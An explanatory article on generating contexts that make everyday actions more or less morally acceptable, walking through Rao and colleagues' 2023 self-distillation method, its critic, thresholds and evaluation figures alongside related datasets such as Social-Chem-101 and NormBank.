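# Generating contexts that overturn moral judgments through iterative self-distillation

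## What it means for a context to change a moral judgment

Most moral judgments about everyday conduct depend on circumstances that a short description leaves out. Setting a fire sounds dangerous, but it is unremarkable at a barbecue and a crime when done for revenge. Researchers have tried to train language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) to supply the missing circumstances. The best documented attempt is *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which trains a model to write circumstances that would make a given action more or less acceptable.

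An *action* is a short description of something a person does that doesn't specify the circumstances, such as "setting a fire". The *default judgment* is how people judge that description alone, in this case "it's dangerous". A *context* is text added to the description that makes the action more or less acceptable (the 2023 paper's word is "contextualization"). It can be as short as "at a BBQ" or combine several facts, such as "when you're camping in a field of dry grass". The *direction* is whether the context should raise or lower acceptability (the paper's term is "moral variance"). The *rationale* is a sentence explaining the context's effect. For example, setting a fire in a field of dry grass is worse "because it's likely to burn out of control".

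The task takes an action and a direction as input and produces a context and a rationale. In Rao and colleagues' training format, the direction is either "more ethical" or "more unethical". The input doesn't include the default judgment, so the model isn't told whether people approve of the action without context. It only has to make the action more or less acceptable than it was. The output format also has no option to decline. Rao and colleagues concede that there may be no context that justifies an act like genocide, but they leave recognizing such cases to others because the actions they study are everyday ones.

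### Defeasibility

Someone who hears "setting a fire" can reasonably conclude that it is dangerous, but will drop that conclusion on learning that the fire is for a barbecue. Such conclusions are *defeasible*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a defeasible argument as one whose premises support its conclusion without guaranteeing it, so further information can defeat it. In the standard example, one infers from "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, then takes that back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In deductive logic, by contrast, adding premises never removes a conclusion that already followed.

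*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea that new facts can change a conclusion into a task for language models. If a drinking glass falls, it presumably breaks, but this becomes less likely if we learn that it fell onto a pile of laundry. The paper calls a new fact a "weakener" if a person who learns it would find the conclusion less likely to be true, and a "strengthener" if they would find it more likely. It applies this to social norms by treating the norm itself as the conclusion. For example, "It is good to respect your parents" is weakened by learning that the parents are abusive.

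Rao and colleagues kept this vocabulary but changed what it applies to. For Rudinger and colleagues, a strengthener supports the *judgment*, whereas for Rao and colleagues it makes the *action* more acceptable. The two definitions agree when people approve of the action and conflict when they disapprove. For example, a good excuse for being rude weakens the judgment "it's rude" but counts as strengthening in the 2023 data. Rao and colleagues made this change deliberately, objecting that earlier work had concentrated on the defeasibility of assumed judgments and neglected that of the situations themselves.

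A context can change a moral judgment in more than one way. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which give a reason for the opposite conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which break the usual link between premise and conclusion. "At a BBQ" looks like undercutting, since a fire in a grill lacks what normally makes fires alarming. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of lying to a friend to protect the friend's life. This looks more like rebutting, because the reason against lying still applies but is outweighed by a stronger one.

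Some philosophers go further and hold that a feature that counts in favor of an action in one context can count against it in another. This view is called holism about reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates it with a funny remark. The fact that the remark is funny may be a reason to make it in one setting, a reason not to in another, and no reason at all in a third. If holism is right, nobody can list in advance the features that always make an action better, which is some support for letting a model write contexts freely for each action.

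### Shifting a verdict and overturning it

A context *shifts* a judgment when it makes the action any more or less acceptable, and *overturns* it when the action goes from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse. As an idealization, let v(a) be how acceptable people find action a, with positive numbers meaning acceptable and negative numbers unacceptable, and let v(a, c) be how acceptable they find it once they know context c. To shift the judgment as requested, a context only has to make v(a, c) higher or lower than v(a), whichever was requested. To overturn it, the context must give v(a, c) the opposite sign from v(a).

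Three actions from the dataset that Rao and colleagues released show the difference. The contexts appear here in shortened form.

| Action | Default judgment | Context meant to raise acceptability | Context meant to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting your mom borrow your car | It's nice | She can't afford a car and has a job interview | She is driving drunk or on drugs |
| Flaking out on someone | It's rude | That person has been doing damage to themselves or to someone else | A close friend is going through a hard time and needs you |
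| Not wanting to be friends with my ex | It's ok | The breakup was very bad and the ex is seeing someone new | The two have kids together |

Lending the car for a job interview makes a nice act nicer, so the judgment doesn't change. The context in which the mother is drunk does overturn the default, and most people would readily agree. Flaking out is rude by default, and a friend in need makes it ruder, so only a context that makes it more acceptable could overturn the judgment. It is doubtful that the one in the table does, since a person who is harming themselves may need company more than most. When the default is clearly good or clearly bad, only a context that pushes in the opposite direction can overturn it. "To get revenge" cannot overturn "it's dangerous" because it only makes the fire worse.

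The human raters employed by Rao and colleagues judged whether a context shifted the action's moral standing in the requested direction, and whether it did so "significantly" or "slightly". Even a significant shift may not overturn the default judgment, and the paper does not report how many do. Its results are therefore evidence about how contexts shift judgments. Measuring how often contexts overturn them would require scoring that takes the default judgment into account.

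A context can overturn a verdict without showing that the default was a mistake. Often it picks out a narrower kind of act. "Setting a fire is dangerous" and "setting a fire at a barbecue is fine" can both be true, just as birds fly and penguins don't. *Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) defends this reading for moral rules in general. On this account, "stealing is wrong" is a generic sentence like "tigers are striped". It can be true despite exceptions, and it doesn't specify how many there are. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1 percent of ticks do.

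The same paper concludes that if a rule carries no information about how often it holds, it gives only weak grounds for a verdict on any particular case, even a provisional one. This is a problem for the rival, defeasible view, defended by the philosopher John Horty, which treats moral rules as defaults that one may apply until something defeats them. Writing contexts doesn't require settling the dispute, because the task needs only the fact that people give verdicts on bare actions and revise them. But the dispute is a reason not to read too much into the default judgment, which may reflect little more than the typical case that came to someone's mind.

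### Whose rules of thumb

The actions come from Social-Chem-101, a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb that Forbes, Hwang and colleagues published in *Social Chemistry 101* (2020). Crowdworkers wrote the rules in response to 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 of these were post titles from the Reddit forum r/confessions, and 30,000 were titles from r/amitheasshole, where people ask strangers to judge their part in a quarrel. Another 30,000 were sentences from ROCStories, a corpus of short everyday stories, and 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. For each situation, a worker wrote one to five rules, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old.

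Every rule joins a judgment to an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am." Each rule had to make sense without the situation behind it and apply beyond that situation, so workers could not write that failing to tip a cashier last Tuesday was rude. A worker then separated the judgment from the action, turning "It's good to care for the elderly" into "it's good" and "caring for the elderly". The collection is a suitable starting point because the actions already lack most of their particulars, though some, such as "being angry when your friend talks to someone you used to date", still include a fair amount of context.

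The default judgment attached to an action was worded by one worker, not derived from a poll, although Forbes and colleagues did have workers estimate how many people would agree. Rules written for the same situation can also conflict. The rules for "Punching a friend who stole from me" include both that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge.

Forbes and colleagues restrict their claims to the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America. Of the 137 workers, 89 percent identified as white and 94 percent had spent ten or more years in the United States. When 50 workers each labelled the same 400 rules, women and people in more urban places tended to expect wider agreement with the judgments. All this matters little for judgments about setting fires, but more for those about kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting, which Forbes and colleagues say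 varies drastically in acceptability by culture.

### What earlier systems left out

Earlier work also collected circumstances that change a social judgment. For *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to state the conditions under which a behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected, choosing from menus of settings, features of the environment, roles, personal attributes and other behaviors. Rao and colleagues object that such fixed categories narrow context and fragment it.

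The complaint is only partly fair. Workers could add their own conditions, although about 94 percent of the conditions they used fell within the given scheme. They could also combine conditions, which can change the verdict. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, it is okay for a waiter to drink soda, and okay to drink soda while working, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. Menus do handle small pieces of story badly, such as the mother who has no car and needs to get to an interview. However, NormBank directly records changes of verdict, such as from "okay" to "unexpected", which the 2023 scores leave out.

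Pyatkin and colleagues' system, ClarifyDelphi, asks the user for context. If told that someone lied to a friend, it might ask why. Training favored questions whose imagined answers led Delphi, an older model that rates actions as bad, ok or good, to give more divergent verdicts. Here too, the evaluation came closer than the training to testing whether context overturns a judgment, because raters had to say whether they could think of an answer that would *flip* their own. Rao and colleagues consider this kind of context too elementary because it comes one answer at a time.

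Neither system produces a rationale, which is the gap Rao and colleagues stress most. A rationale gives readers something to check, but it is also generated text, so it does not prove that the model arrived at the context for the stated reason.

### Teacher, student, critic

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on examples of one task, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. In *distillation*, a large model, the *teacher*, writes the examples, and a smaller model, the *student*, is fine-tuned on them. In the 2023 work, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the student was Flan-T5, with 3 billion.

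A *critic* is a model that scores text. This one learned from human ratings to estimate whether a context moves the judgment in the requested direction. Earlier work gave some reason to think that scoring is easier than writing. On social norms, a classifier that Rudinger and colleagues trained correctly distinguished strengtheners from weakeners 86.2 percent of the time, compared with 87.6 percent for people. Their best text-writing models produced a sentence with the intended effect at most 68 percent of the time. However, part of the classifier's success didn't depend on the norm. A classifier that saw only the added fact still got 71.6 percent right, while always giving the more common answer would have scored about 52 percent. Rudinger and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the workers' writing that gave away the answer.

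Rao and colleagues use *self-distillation* to mean fine-tuning a model on its own filtered output. The student writes new contexts, the critic and a repetition check remove some of them, and the student trains on the rest.

In papers from 2026, "self-distillation" often means something different. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, describe a method in which a model attempts a problem, for example in math, while a copy of the model sees the same problem along with extra information, such as a correct solution. At each token (a word or piece of a word) of the attempt, training pulls the model's probabilities for the next token toward those of the better-informed copy. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) also describes one model in two roles. The guidance comes from the copy's extra information rather than from a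 critic that accepts or rejects whole answers.

Findings about the newer method therefore do not necessarily apply to the older one. Adhinarta and colleagues found that a prominent version, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), lowered accuracy on unseen coding problems for all three models they tested, by between 0.5 and 9.9 points. This is not evidence against Rao and colleagues' procedure, which has no better-informed copy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, by Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), makes a more relevant comparison. On mathematical reasoning, it made little difference to the newer method whether the solution shown to the copy was correct, but ordinary fine-tuning produced significantly weaker students from incorrect solutions than from correct ones. The 2023 student learns by ordinary fine-tuning,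 so if the same holds for moral contexts, the bad examples that its critic lets through will weaken it.

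## How the model proposes contexts

To get the student's first examples, Rao and colleagues had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write contexts for 60,000 actions from Social-Chem-101. The prompt told it to "write down a situation in which the action is more ethical" and give a reason, or the same with "unethical". It ended with the action and the label "Situation:" for GPT-3 to complete. The prompt was *zero-shot*, meaning that it contained no worked examples. The researchers also tried prompts with examples, but they read the outputs and found that the zero-shot prompt performed well, and it used fewer tokens per request.

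GPT-3 wrote the context first and then the rationale. A language model generates text one token at a time, based on the tokens before it, so the rationale could draw on the context but couldn't influence it. As a result, GPT-3 wrote a rationale even when the context was weak.

Two contexts per direction would make four per action, or 240,000 in all. Rao and colleagues report 212,000, about 3.5 per action, and don't explain the missing 28,000. Some may have been repeats, since the published algorithm also runs GPT-3's output through the redundancy filter, which drops contexts that duplicate an earlier one. The critic later rejected more than half of the 212,000.

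### Ten attempts per direction

After fine-tuning on the remaining seed data, the student takes only an action and a direction as input, without an instruction. For actions that weren't in the seed data, it generates ten contexts with rationales in each direction, or twenty per action. Calls to GPT-3 were expensive, and the much smaller student can generate many more candidates for the same money.

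Generating ten different contexts from one input requires some randomness. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding method then picks one. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same context. *Nucleus sampling* instead ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and picks one of them at random, weighted by probability. Rao and colleagues set p to 0.9.

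Suppose the student has written "at a" as a context for setting a fire, and gives "campsite" a probability of 0.50, "barbecue" 0.30, "beach" 0.15 and "funeral" 0.05. Greedy decoding picks "campsite" every time. In nucleus sampling, the top two words add up to only 0.80, which is below the threshold, so the method also keeps "beach" and drops "funeral". It then divides the three remaining probabilities by their total of 0.95, giving about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

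The model samples again at every token, so a longer context is more likely to differ from the greedy one, which always uses the most probable token. If sampling picked the most probable token 80 percent of the time, a twelve-token context would match the greedy one only about 7 percent of the time (0.8 to the power of 12). Much of that variety may be only in the wording, since "at a barbecue" and "during a cookout" are different samples that express the same idea.

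GPT-3 also ran with p = 0.9, plus a "presence penalty" and a "frequency penalty" of 0.5 each. The first lowers the score of any token that GPT-3 has already used in its answer, and the second lowers it further with each use. Both penalties discourage repetition within an answer, but they don't stop a later context for an action from repeating an earlier one, because GPT-3 is prompted for one situation at a time.

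Rao and colleagues write in the main text that the student's ten attempts come from nucleus sampling, but their algorithm box has "Top 10 beams", which implies *beam search*. Beam search involves no chance: at each step it extends the ten most probable partial texts and keeps the ten most probable results, so the final texts are often nearly identical. The main text is probably right, because the later tests of the student also used nucleus sampling, and the box applies the same ten-beam step to GPT-3, which contradicts the account of two sampled contexts per direction.

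The choice of decoding method would affect how varied the contexts are. Ziems and colleagues trained three models to write conditions like those in NormBank, and compared decoding methods. With beam search, 65 percent of the conditions from T5, the model from which Flan-T5 derives, were already on NormBank's menus, compared with 30 percent with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. Raters found the resulting situations correct about equally often (40 and 42 percent), though beam search produced fewer sets of conditions that couldn't all be true at once. The other two models also produced more conditions from the menus with beam search, by smaller margins.

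### The kinds of context that result

Rao and colleagues sorted 200 contexts from the finished dataset by hand, so their results describe only the student's proposals that passed the filters. Many of the contexts specify the role of the person acting or of someone else in the scene. Others give an object, a time or a place, or describe how the people involved are related and how they treat each other. The average context in the dataset is 11.7 words long.

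The researchers also ran a topic-modelling program, which groups texts by subject, on 10,000 contexts. The largest group, about pets, had 191 members, less than 2 percent of the total. Projects and vulnerable people followed with 162 each, then the public (143), supervisors (124), safety (123) and gifts (121). No subject dominates, but some provide reasons that apply to many actions. For example, the context "they are in a vulnerable state" makes taking advantage of people less acceptable, and it would do the same for many other actions.

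The borrowed car example shows that a rationale doesn't always explain how the context affects the judgment. When the mother needs the car for a job interview, the rationale is that lending it "demonstrates kindness and generosity towards your mother", which would be just as true without the interview. When she is driving drunk or on drugs, the rationale is that she could put other people in danger, which does explain the context's effect.

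For "not wanting to be friends with my ex", both rationales depend on their contexts. After a bad breakup, friendship would be awkward. If the former couple has children, refusing to be friends confuses the children and makes it harder to raise them together.

In each example, both contexts could hold at once. The mother could be both drunk and on her way to a job interview, and people with children have bad breakups too. The model handles each direction separately, so nothing requires the two contexts to differ in only one fact. Each pair shows two considerations that matter but not which would outweigh the other if both applied. Another published example, "knowing where someone lives", comes closer to a controlled comparison because only the purpose changes, from helping a person in need to spying on them.

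### No way to answer "none"

Neither the GPT-3 prompt nor the student's format allows the model to decline, so the student never trains on an example in which the right answer is that no context exists. A fluent answer is therefore not evidence that the model found a good context.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) starts from 544 short dilemmas, each with two choices, one of which breaks a moral rule. For each dilemma, GPT-4o wrote up to three contexts in favor of breaking the rule, and it could leave a context blank. One context describes the benefits, another describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, and a third makes the person who benefits a relative or friend. In one dilemma, for example, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill a gang's leader. The added contexts are that this could prevent further crimes,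 that the hostages can be heard screaming on a recording, or that the hostages are your family.

GPT-4o had to leave the choices, the number of people and the main outcomes unchanged, and to omit any context that didn't fit. After the researchers' review, little more than a third of the possible contexts remained, and 242 dilemmas had dropped out. Coverage varied with the subject of the dilemma. Of the 55 dilemmas about killing, 49 received a context about a relative or friend, compared with one of the 56 about cheating. None of the dilemmas about cheating received an emotional context.

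These kinds of context rarely fitted cheating under these restrictions, but other contexts might still excuse it. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the dilemmas, the contexts that remained raised the share who would break the rule by 8 to 12 percentage points on average. Contexts about relatives and friends had the largest effect and those about benefits the smallest.

### Fixing the structure in advance

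NormBank also fixes the categories of context but leaves the choice of context to people. Ziems and colleagues based the categories on the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to theater, with its settings, roles and scripts. GPT-3 generated some of the options within these categories, including 928 roles across 129 settings, from prompts such as "some roles at a casino:". Workers then combined the options. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or a patient who is checking in. NormBank contains 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.63 conditions each.

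In this arrangement, the language model suggests what might be present in a scene, and a person decides what difference it makes. Other people rated only 55 percent of a sample of the workers' situations as correct. Text-davinci-003, the model that supplied the 2023 seed data, did slightly better at 61 percent when Ziems and colleagues prompted it with examples, but they found that it tended to leave situations underspecified. When prompted for a situation in which people would expect someone to leave a backyard gate open, it specified only that the person is the homeowner. A smaller model trained on NormBank added that the owner might be working outside.

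The roles, times and places that Rao and colleagues found in their sample would mostly fit NormBank's categories. But Ziems and colleagues concede that some situations can't reasonably be broken down into a list of conditions.

A template can also specify how the facts cause one another. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of template to build a benchmark called OffTheRails. Every scenario involves a harm and a benefit. The harm is either a means to the benefit or a side effect, it is either avoidable or bound to happen anyway, and the main character either causes it or fails to prevent it. These three choices give eight versions of each scenario, so 50 scenarios produce 400 test items.

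In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park, which would temporarily deprive residents of a place they love. In the version where the harm is inevitable, residents would lose the park anyway because of a city mandate. In the version where Noor only fails to prevent the harm, a colleague renovates the park.

GPT-4 wrote the pieces in two stages because it couldn't reliably tell means from side effects when writing both in one answer. The first stage used a separate request for each, and a person supervised the results. In the second stage, GPT-4 added, without supervision, the sentences about whether the harm was avoidable and whether the character acted. Joining the pieces produced the finished stories.

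Fränken and colleagues had 80 people rate harms and benefits from ten scenarios on a seven-point scale from very bad to very good. Severe harms scored 1.42 points lower than mild ones, and large benefits scored 0.69 points higher than small ones, so GPT-4 had varied their strength as intended. They then kept only the mild versions, because a severe harm can mask other effects, and asked 100 people how permissible each action was and whether the character intended the harm. Each of the 80 items received 20 ratings. The table gives the average differences with 95 percent credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true difference with 95 percent probability under the statistical model.

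| Comparison | Difference in permissibility | Difference in intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Acting minus failing to prevent | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People were less accepting of a harm when it was a means to an end, and especially when it was avoidable. Fränken and colleagues also predicted that people would judge causing a harm more harshly than failing to prevent it, but they report no credible effect. Their interval for permissibility does exclude zero, but in the opposite direction from their prediction, as people found causing the harm slightly more permissible.

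The researchers call the effects rather weak and offer some reasons. Failing to stop a colleague may not feel like failing to stop a runaway trolley, the standard case in this literature. Even when a template fixes the wording of a story, readers fill in what it leaves open. They may assume that if Noor didn't renovate the park, someone else would, which makes the distinction between avoidable and inevitable harm less clear.

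Structured contexts make causes easier to identify. Two versions of Noor's story can be identical except for the city mandate, so a difference in their ratings is evidence about the effect of inevitability. The stories of the drunk mother and the mother with the interview differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. However, somebody has to decide beforehand which features of a structured context matter, and a fact, such as having children with an ex, that matters for one particular action may never come up.

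In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) group scenarios by how people judged them, and so learn a separate set of moral contexts for each action. This avoids choosing the features in advance, but it requires human judgments, which would be hard to collect for the 115,000 actions in the 2023 dataset. Free proposal needs neither a template nor new human judgments for each action. However, the way the student writes a context doesn't ensure that it has the requested effect, so the method relies entirely on the critic for that.

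## The critic that decides whether a context works

To train the critic, Rao and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate contexts and rationales written by GPT-3. Three workers rated each of the 20,000 contexts, which covered 11,000 actions.

Each worker read a sentence saying that the action is more ethical (or more unethical) when the context holds, because of the rationale. The worker then judged whether the context really makes the action more ethical or more unethical, as requested. "Yes" meant that it does, "Neutral" that it has no effect, and "Opposite" that it has the reverse effect. For example, if the request is to make setting a fire more ethical, "at a barbecue" should get a "Yes", "on a Tuesday" a "Neutral", and "in a field of dry grass" an "Opposite". Workers also answered a follow-up question about whether the rationale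 explained the effect.

Rao and colleagues merged "Neutral" and "Opposite" into a single label, "invalid", and took the majority vote, so a context that gets one vote for each of the three original labels is invalid by two to one. Merging them makes sense for a filter, which should drop both. But it wastes some material, since a context with the opposite effect is a good context for the other direction and would only need a new rationale.

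### What the rating question leaves out

Workers judged how the context would affect the morality of the action if it were true. Nobody asked them whether the context was likely or fit the action naturally. For example, setting a fire to drive off an alien invasion is more ethical than just setting a fire, so the correct answer is "Yes" even though an alien invasion is unlikely.

The method that Rao and colleagues adapted did include a check of this kind. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write statements about everyday causes and effects, such as that someone who starts running gets in shape. They trained a critic on human ratings to filter the statements, then trained a smaller model on those that passed. Raters could call a statement "always/often" true, "sometimes/likely" true, "farfetched/never" true, invalid, or too unfamiliar to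 judge. Only the first two counted as acceptance, so the critic's training data included far-fetched statements labeled as rejected.

Contexts that change a moral judgment are often exceptions, so copying that scale, which measures frequency, would penalize rare but instructive ones, such as lying to save a friend's life. A separate question about whether the situation could plausibly arise would have avoided this problem. Without one, nothing leads the critic to reject implausible contexts unless they also tended to get "Neutral" or "Opposite" ratings.

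A stricter critic would not make up for this, because a higher threshold can't add a criterion that the labels never contained. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyzed models that repeatedly retrain on their own filtered output. They proved that in linear regression, such a model ends up at the center of what the filter accepts. If that center is wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse. A more selective filter changes how fast the model reaches that center but not where it ends up. Their experiments with a generator of handwritten digits and a small language model fit the theory. Rao and colleagues ran only a few rounds, so this long-run result applies only loosely to their method.

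### From ratings to a score

The critic is DeBERTa-V3-Large, a pretrained language model suited to classifying text, with a small two-layer network on top that outputs a score between 0 and 1. Its input is the action, a marker for the direction, and the context. Rao and colleagues used 80 percent of the rated data for training, 10 percent for choosing settings (the validation set) and 10 percent for testing. Training took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

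About three quarters of the rated contexts were valid. A classifier trained on such data can do well by approving nearly everything, so Rao and colleagues weighted errors on invalid contexts more heavily during training, in proportion to the imbalance, presumably by a factor of three. This weighting pushes scores below the actual probability that a context is valid. Ideally, a context with probability p of being valid would score p / (p + 3(1 − p)), so a score of 0.8 would mean a probability of about 92 percent, and 0.96 almost 99 percent. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, and human raters later accepted only 85.9 percent of a sample from the dataset filtered at 0.96.

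The critic's input omits the rationale, although the workers had read it. The rationale may have persuaded a worker who would have answered "Neutral" to the context alone, and the critic has to predict the resulting answer without it. Rao and colleagues left rationales out because a preliminary check found that a good context came with a good rationale more than 90 percent of the time. That is a fair reason not to filter rationales separately, but it doesn't show that workers would have given the same ratings without them.

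A score also doesn't show what it depends on. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and supporting reasons from people and language models on 500 moral questions. The models' verdicts often matched the human majority, but even then they put different weight on considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. A critic that outputs only a number could likewise agree with the raters for reasons different from theirs.

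One way to investigate is to hide part of the input, as West and colleagues did. They measured average precision, which summarizes how well the scores rank good statements above bad ones, with 100 being perfect. Random scores got 79.3, a critic given only the event got 86.2, one given only the stated cause or effect got 81.9, and the full critic got 94.0. An ensemble that scored the two parts separately got 87.1, so about half of the full critic's advantage over chance came from scoring them together. Rao and colleagues report no such test. It would have been useful because "to help a person in need" sounds good after almost any action, and Rudinger and colleagues' classifier had already done well above chance when given only the added fact.

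### Where to set the threshold

A filter needs a cutoff, and the choice involves a trade-off. *Precision* is the share of accepted contexts that are valid. *Recall* is the share of valid contexts that the critic accepts. Suppose the student proposes nine contexts that should make setting a fire more ethical, with these invented scores:

| Context | Critic's score | Raters' verdict |
|---|---|---|
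| At a barbecue | 0.99 | Valid |
| To keep warm after getting lost in the snow | 0.97 | Valid |
| In your own fireplace | 0.93 | Valid |
| To impress your friends | 0.86 | Invalid |
| To signal to a rescue plane | 0.84 | Valid |
| To cook for your family | 0.74 | Valid |
| To clear dead leaves, with a permit | 0.61 | Valid |
| On a Tuesday | 0.30 | Invalid |
| In a field of dry grass | 0.03 | Invalid |

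With a threshold of 0.8, the critic accepts five contexts, of which four are valid, so precision is 80 percent. Six contexts are valid in all, so recall is 67 percent. With a threshold of 0.96, the critic accepts only the first two, both valid, so precision rises to 100 percent and recall falls to 33 percent.

Rao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 for the data that trained the intermediate students, after plotting precision against recall on the validation set. The plot marks a recall of 0.8, at which the critic discards one valid context in five. They raised the threshold to 0.96 for the released dataset, which also trained the final student.

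Rao and colleagues trained the first student on 85,000 of GPT-3's 212,000 contexts, or 40 percent. The critic may not have removed all the rest. A student trained without the critic had 143,000 examples, so something else, perhaps the redundancy filter, seems to have removed 69,000 contexts. If so, the critic rejected about 41 percent of the 143,000 that reached it.

The case for discarding so many good examples depends on how much harm the bad ones do. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured this for computer code, where tests can establish whether a program works. They trained a model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems and varied the share that were correct. The model's improvement on unseen problems was roughly proportional to that share. It solved 7.39 percentage points more of them than before when all the training solutions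 were correct, 5.37 when three quarters were, 3.59 when half were, and 1.89 when a quarter were. But withholding three quarters of the correct solutions made no measurable difference, as long as enough remained to fill the training set.

This favors a high threshold, particularly for a student that can easily write more contexts. But self-distillation with a strict filter can run out of data, as *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports for models that generated only a few candidates per question. A moral critic's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. If it tends to give low scores to subtle or unusual contexts, a high threshold will remove those first, and generating more candidates will mostly add obvious ones.

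West and colleagues found that the share of statements with distinct wording rose from 68 percent before filtering to 80 percent with their critic's strictest filter. They call this surprising, as they had worried that the critic would keep only safe, similar statements. Filtering also improved accuracy, with human raters accepting 78.5 percent of the unfiltered statements, 88.4 percent after the critic removed the worst-scoring fifth, and 96.4 percent when only 38 percent remained.

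### Reading the test figures

On the test set, the critic's accuracy was 0.86, its F1 score was 0.92, and the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.98. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if precision and recall are both high.

These figures look less impressive when compared with those of a critic that accepts every context. If three quarters of the contexts are valid, such a critic has an accuracy and precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.86. The trained critic's accuracy is 0.11 higher and its F1 is 0.06 higher.

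The figures also allow a rough reconstruction of what the critic got right. For every 1,000 test contexts, an accuracy of 0.86 means 140 errors. For F1 to be 0.92 as well, the critic must have correctly accepted about 805 contexts, which leaves only about 55 correct rejections. The 140 errors could be of either kind:

- If they were all bad contexts that the critic accepted, it caught only 55 of 195 bad contexts.
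- If they were all good contexts that it rejected, it caught every bad one, but accepting everything would have been right 945 times out of 1,000.

Because the published figures are rounded, they allow for as many as 140 correct rejections. If exactly a quarter of the test contexts were invalid, the figures are possible only if the unrounded values were near the limits of that rounding, and the critic would have caught about half of the invalid ones. Rao and colleagues don't state the cutoff they used for the accuracy and F1 figures, and at a cutoff of 0.8 or 0.96 the critic may reject more bad contexts than it did in the test. Still, the critic's whole job is to catch bad contexts, and how well it does so is largely unclear from the published figures.

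The third figure, an area of 0.98 under the precision-recall curve, is more encouraging. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, and a perfect critic would have an area of 1. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a random classifier's area equals the share of positive cases, so the 0.98 should be compared with 0.75 or a little more rather than 0.5. Even so, the 0.98 means that nearly all the contexts with the highest scores were valid, which is what matters for a filter with a high threshold.

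Precision also depends on the share of candidates that are valid. In an example from Saito and Rehmsmeier, a classifier with unchanged error rates has a precision of 0.6 when half of the cases are positive and 0.33 when a quarter are. Suppose the moral critic accepts 95 percent of valid contexts and 20 percent of invalid ones. If three quarters of the candidates are valid, 93 percent of the accepted contexts will be valid. If only half are, the figure drops to 83 percent.

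Published estimates of the quality of GPT-3's contexts disagree. In the critic's labeled data, about 75 percent were valid, but Rao and colleagues write elsewhere that only about half were valid to start with, and raters in their later evaluation accepted 56 percent. They don't explain the difference. The later evaluation used a different form that had separate answers for significant and slight effects, which may have made raters stricter. If the lower estimates are more accurate, the critic let through more bad contexts than its test suggests.

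### Contested cases

The validation and test sets include only contexts on which all three workers agreed. Rao and colleagues required this agreement to make the labels trustworthy, since people may reasonably disagree about whether a context makes an action better. The training set also includes contexts with two-to-one votes, so the critic learned from contested cases, but nobody measured how well it does on them.

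A classifier usually scores higher when examples that raters disagreed on are dropped from the test set, because the remaining examples are easier. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies social media posts clear enough for people to judge the values in them. Its precision was 0.721 on a balanced sample of 200 posts and 0.813 on the posts where all three raters agreed, while recall barely changed.

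Questions about conduct show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares the actions that language models prefer with the majority choice of ten people. When fewer than nine in ten people agreed, even the largest models matched the majority only 80-odd percent of the time, and many of the smaller ones did little better than chance. Unlike the critic, those models were not trained on labels from the raters they were compared with, so the effects may differ in size. But the critic probably still does worse on split votes than on unanimous ones, and raters often split on moral contexts.

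### Training a student without the critic

To find out what the critic contributes, Rao and colleagues trained a second version of the first student on GPT-3's contexts without the critic's filtering. This version had about 70 percent more training data.

| | With critic | Without critic |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 85,000 | 143,000 |
| Validity of the greedy context, human raters | 0.54 | 0.51 |
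| Validity of the greedy context, critic | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Valid contexts out of ten samples, human raters | 5.36 | 4.66 |
| Valid rationales, human raters | 0.91 | 0.94 |

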